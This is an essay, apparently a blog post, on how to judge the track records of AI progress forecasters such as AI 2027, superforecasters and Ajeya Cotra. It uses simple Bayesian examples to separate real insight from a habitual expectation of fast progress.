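Their biggest error was expecting a poll to show Americans becoming much more concerned about AI, when it barely moved. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* suggests that a different measure might have been better, since AI does seem much more prominent than a year ago. A reader replied that he trusted the poll more, because the forecasters mostly encounter people who react to AI news, which is a biased sample. One of the forecasters agreed that, without other information, outsiders should trust the poll over his impression, and the same reasoning would also apply to an impression formed from a social media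 feed.

Since then, the evidence has moved in the scenario's favor. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR's November assessment implies that AI is speeding up AI research by an amount the scenario didn't reach until five months later. This measure had been the furthest behind the scenario in February. The November figure, however, relies on one company's data and a different method of estimation.

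The authors' grades need an outside check, and a few people have done one. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a forum post, found that the scenario's predictions for August 2025 had come true in September. The post relied on a newer version of the OSWorld test than the scenario had named. When a reader pointed this out, the post's author acknowledged it but argued that the two versions were interchangeable.

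### Why one fast run can't separate insight from lean

On these results, the groups that expected fast progress did best. They may understand AI better, or they may habitually expect fast progress whatever the evidence.

Suppose each year's progress is either fast or slow. One group always forecasts a fast year, while another studies the evidence and is right 80% of the time in both kinds of year. In a fast year, the first group is certain to be right and the second has an 80% chance. If a reader starts out thinking a group is equally likely to be either kind, a correct forecast in a fast year should lower the estimated chance that it studies the evidence to 44%, and three in a row should lower it to 34%. A slow year would be far more informative, because a group that always forecasts fast progress would certainly be wrong.

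The record since 2022 includes no year of slow AI progress. Adding more questions from the same period adds little evidence, because a forecaster who expects too little from language models will forecast too low on mathematics, programming and revenue together, as the superforecasters did in 2022.

Which group looks most accurate also depends on how fast AI happened to move. The superforecasters would have come out ahead if progress had stalled after GPT-4, and Musk would have if it had been several times faster. After a stall, people would be citing the superforecasters' 2.3% for an Olympiad gold medal as an example of calm judgement. Superforecasters earned their reputation largely on geopolitical questions, where expecting little change is usually right, and the no-change rule did well in the 2022 tournament for the same reason.

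The failed forecasts are still informative. People who forecast 2054 for something that happened in 2026 were wrong about how AI was improving, whatever the reason, so late dates based on the same view deserve less weight. The fast progress itself should also count, unless the reader has already counted it through the time horizons or the Epoch index.

### Remembered forecasters and unscored posts

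Todd names Eric Schmidt as one of the few people who predicted in July 2025 that AI would succeed in mathematics, and recalls that Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit, but if 1,000 commentators each made ten yes-or-no predictions by tossing a coin, about one would get all ten right and about ten more would get nine. A crowd as large as AI's online following is likely to contain somebody with a remarkable record through luck alone. After a surprise, people look for someone who saw it coming, and feeds draw attention to that person.

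It is fairer to judge forecasters by the predictions they make after becoming known, and Kokotajlo does well on that test. He published the scenario *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021, and he already had successful predictions to his name when *AI 2027* came out four years later. A pace of 70% to 90% is a respectable result for a second attempt, though both attempts fall within the same period of fast progress.

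Most online opinion can't be scored. "AGI soon" has no date and no definition, so it can't be wrong. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP) was started partly because public debate about AI rarely produces precise forecasts that events could contradict. Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* grades its own predictions each year, and counts a prediction with several conditions as right only if all of them came true. By that standard, Lee reports, two of last year's ten predictions were right, five were partly right and three were wrong. But even this report's newest forecast, "AGI 2027", has no conditions that could be graded this way.

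*Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, has the same difficulty. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) found three of its major predictions on track and one, that open-source models would fade, clearly wrong. Two were still open and two were too early to grade, so half had no verdict after two years. Posts in a feed are much vaguer than the essay, so the groups with scores are the unusually careful part of each community, and their accuracy is weak evidence of the typical post's accuracy.

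The tasks people can score are also a biased sample of what AGI would have to do. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Ajeya Cotra grades her own predictions and notes that tasks that are easy to specify are disproportionately easy for AI. By August 2026, AI had solved the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad, but she could find no clear case of an AI organizing a child's birthday party from start to finish, and AGI on most definitions would need to do both.

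### What would tell them apart

One way to test a group's insight is to check whether it predicted where AI would progress fastest. A general lean toward fast progress raises every forecast together, so it can't help a group rank them correctly. Four of the benchmarks that the AI Digest's respondents forecast have percentage scores. The respondents expected the biggest gain on FrontierMath, followed by OSWorld, SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. The actual order was OSWorld, Cybench, FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified, and the rank correlation between the two orders is zero. They expected an average gain of 33 percentage points and the actual average was 40, so they had the general pace about right but showed no visible skill at predicting which benchmarks would improve most. This is weak evidence because there are only four benchmarks and they aren't equally hard, but anyone could repeat the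 test with the dozens of questions LEAP asks.

Errors in both directions are another sign that a forecaster is responding to evidence. Cotra finished third in the AI Digest's survey. Planned Obsolescence reports that her forecasts there were somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. For 2026, she chose two tasks in each of five areas: an easier one that she thought AI had an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and a harder one with a 20% chance. People she respects told her she was probably too optimistic. By mid-August AI had done or probably done three of the five easier tasks and, if she counted the mathematics without the writing, one of the harder ones. She judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. Her forecasts imply about four easier tasks and one harder one by December, so she may still be well calibrated.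 She did much of this grading with the help of two AI models.

Forecasters with insight should also do better than simply extending the trend, but the participants in the 2022 tournament did not. It is possible, since an earlier analysis by Metaculus found that its forecasts on AI questions clearly outperformed naive baselines. The hard part is predicting when a trend will change, and in early 2025 the correct forecast was that it would not return to its earlier course.

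A lean would also show up across many questions on unrelated subjects. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. There are far fewer resolved questions about AI.

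The most useful test may come soon. The AI Futures forecasters give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. If we use 50% for them and 5% for an invented sceptical group, the result would favor the forecasters by 10 to 1 if this happens, and the sceptics by only 95 to 50, or 1.9 to 1, if it doesn't. The second ratio is small because the forecasters already gave a 50% chance that it wouldn't happen. A miss would therefore count against them less than many sceptics will claim, and it would take several such misses in a row to discredit them. The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If companies or governments do, the test won't produce a result for either group.
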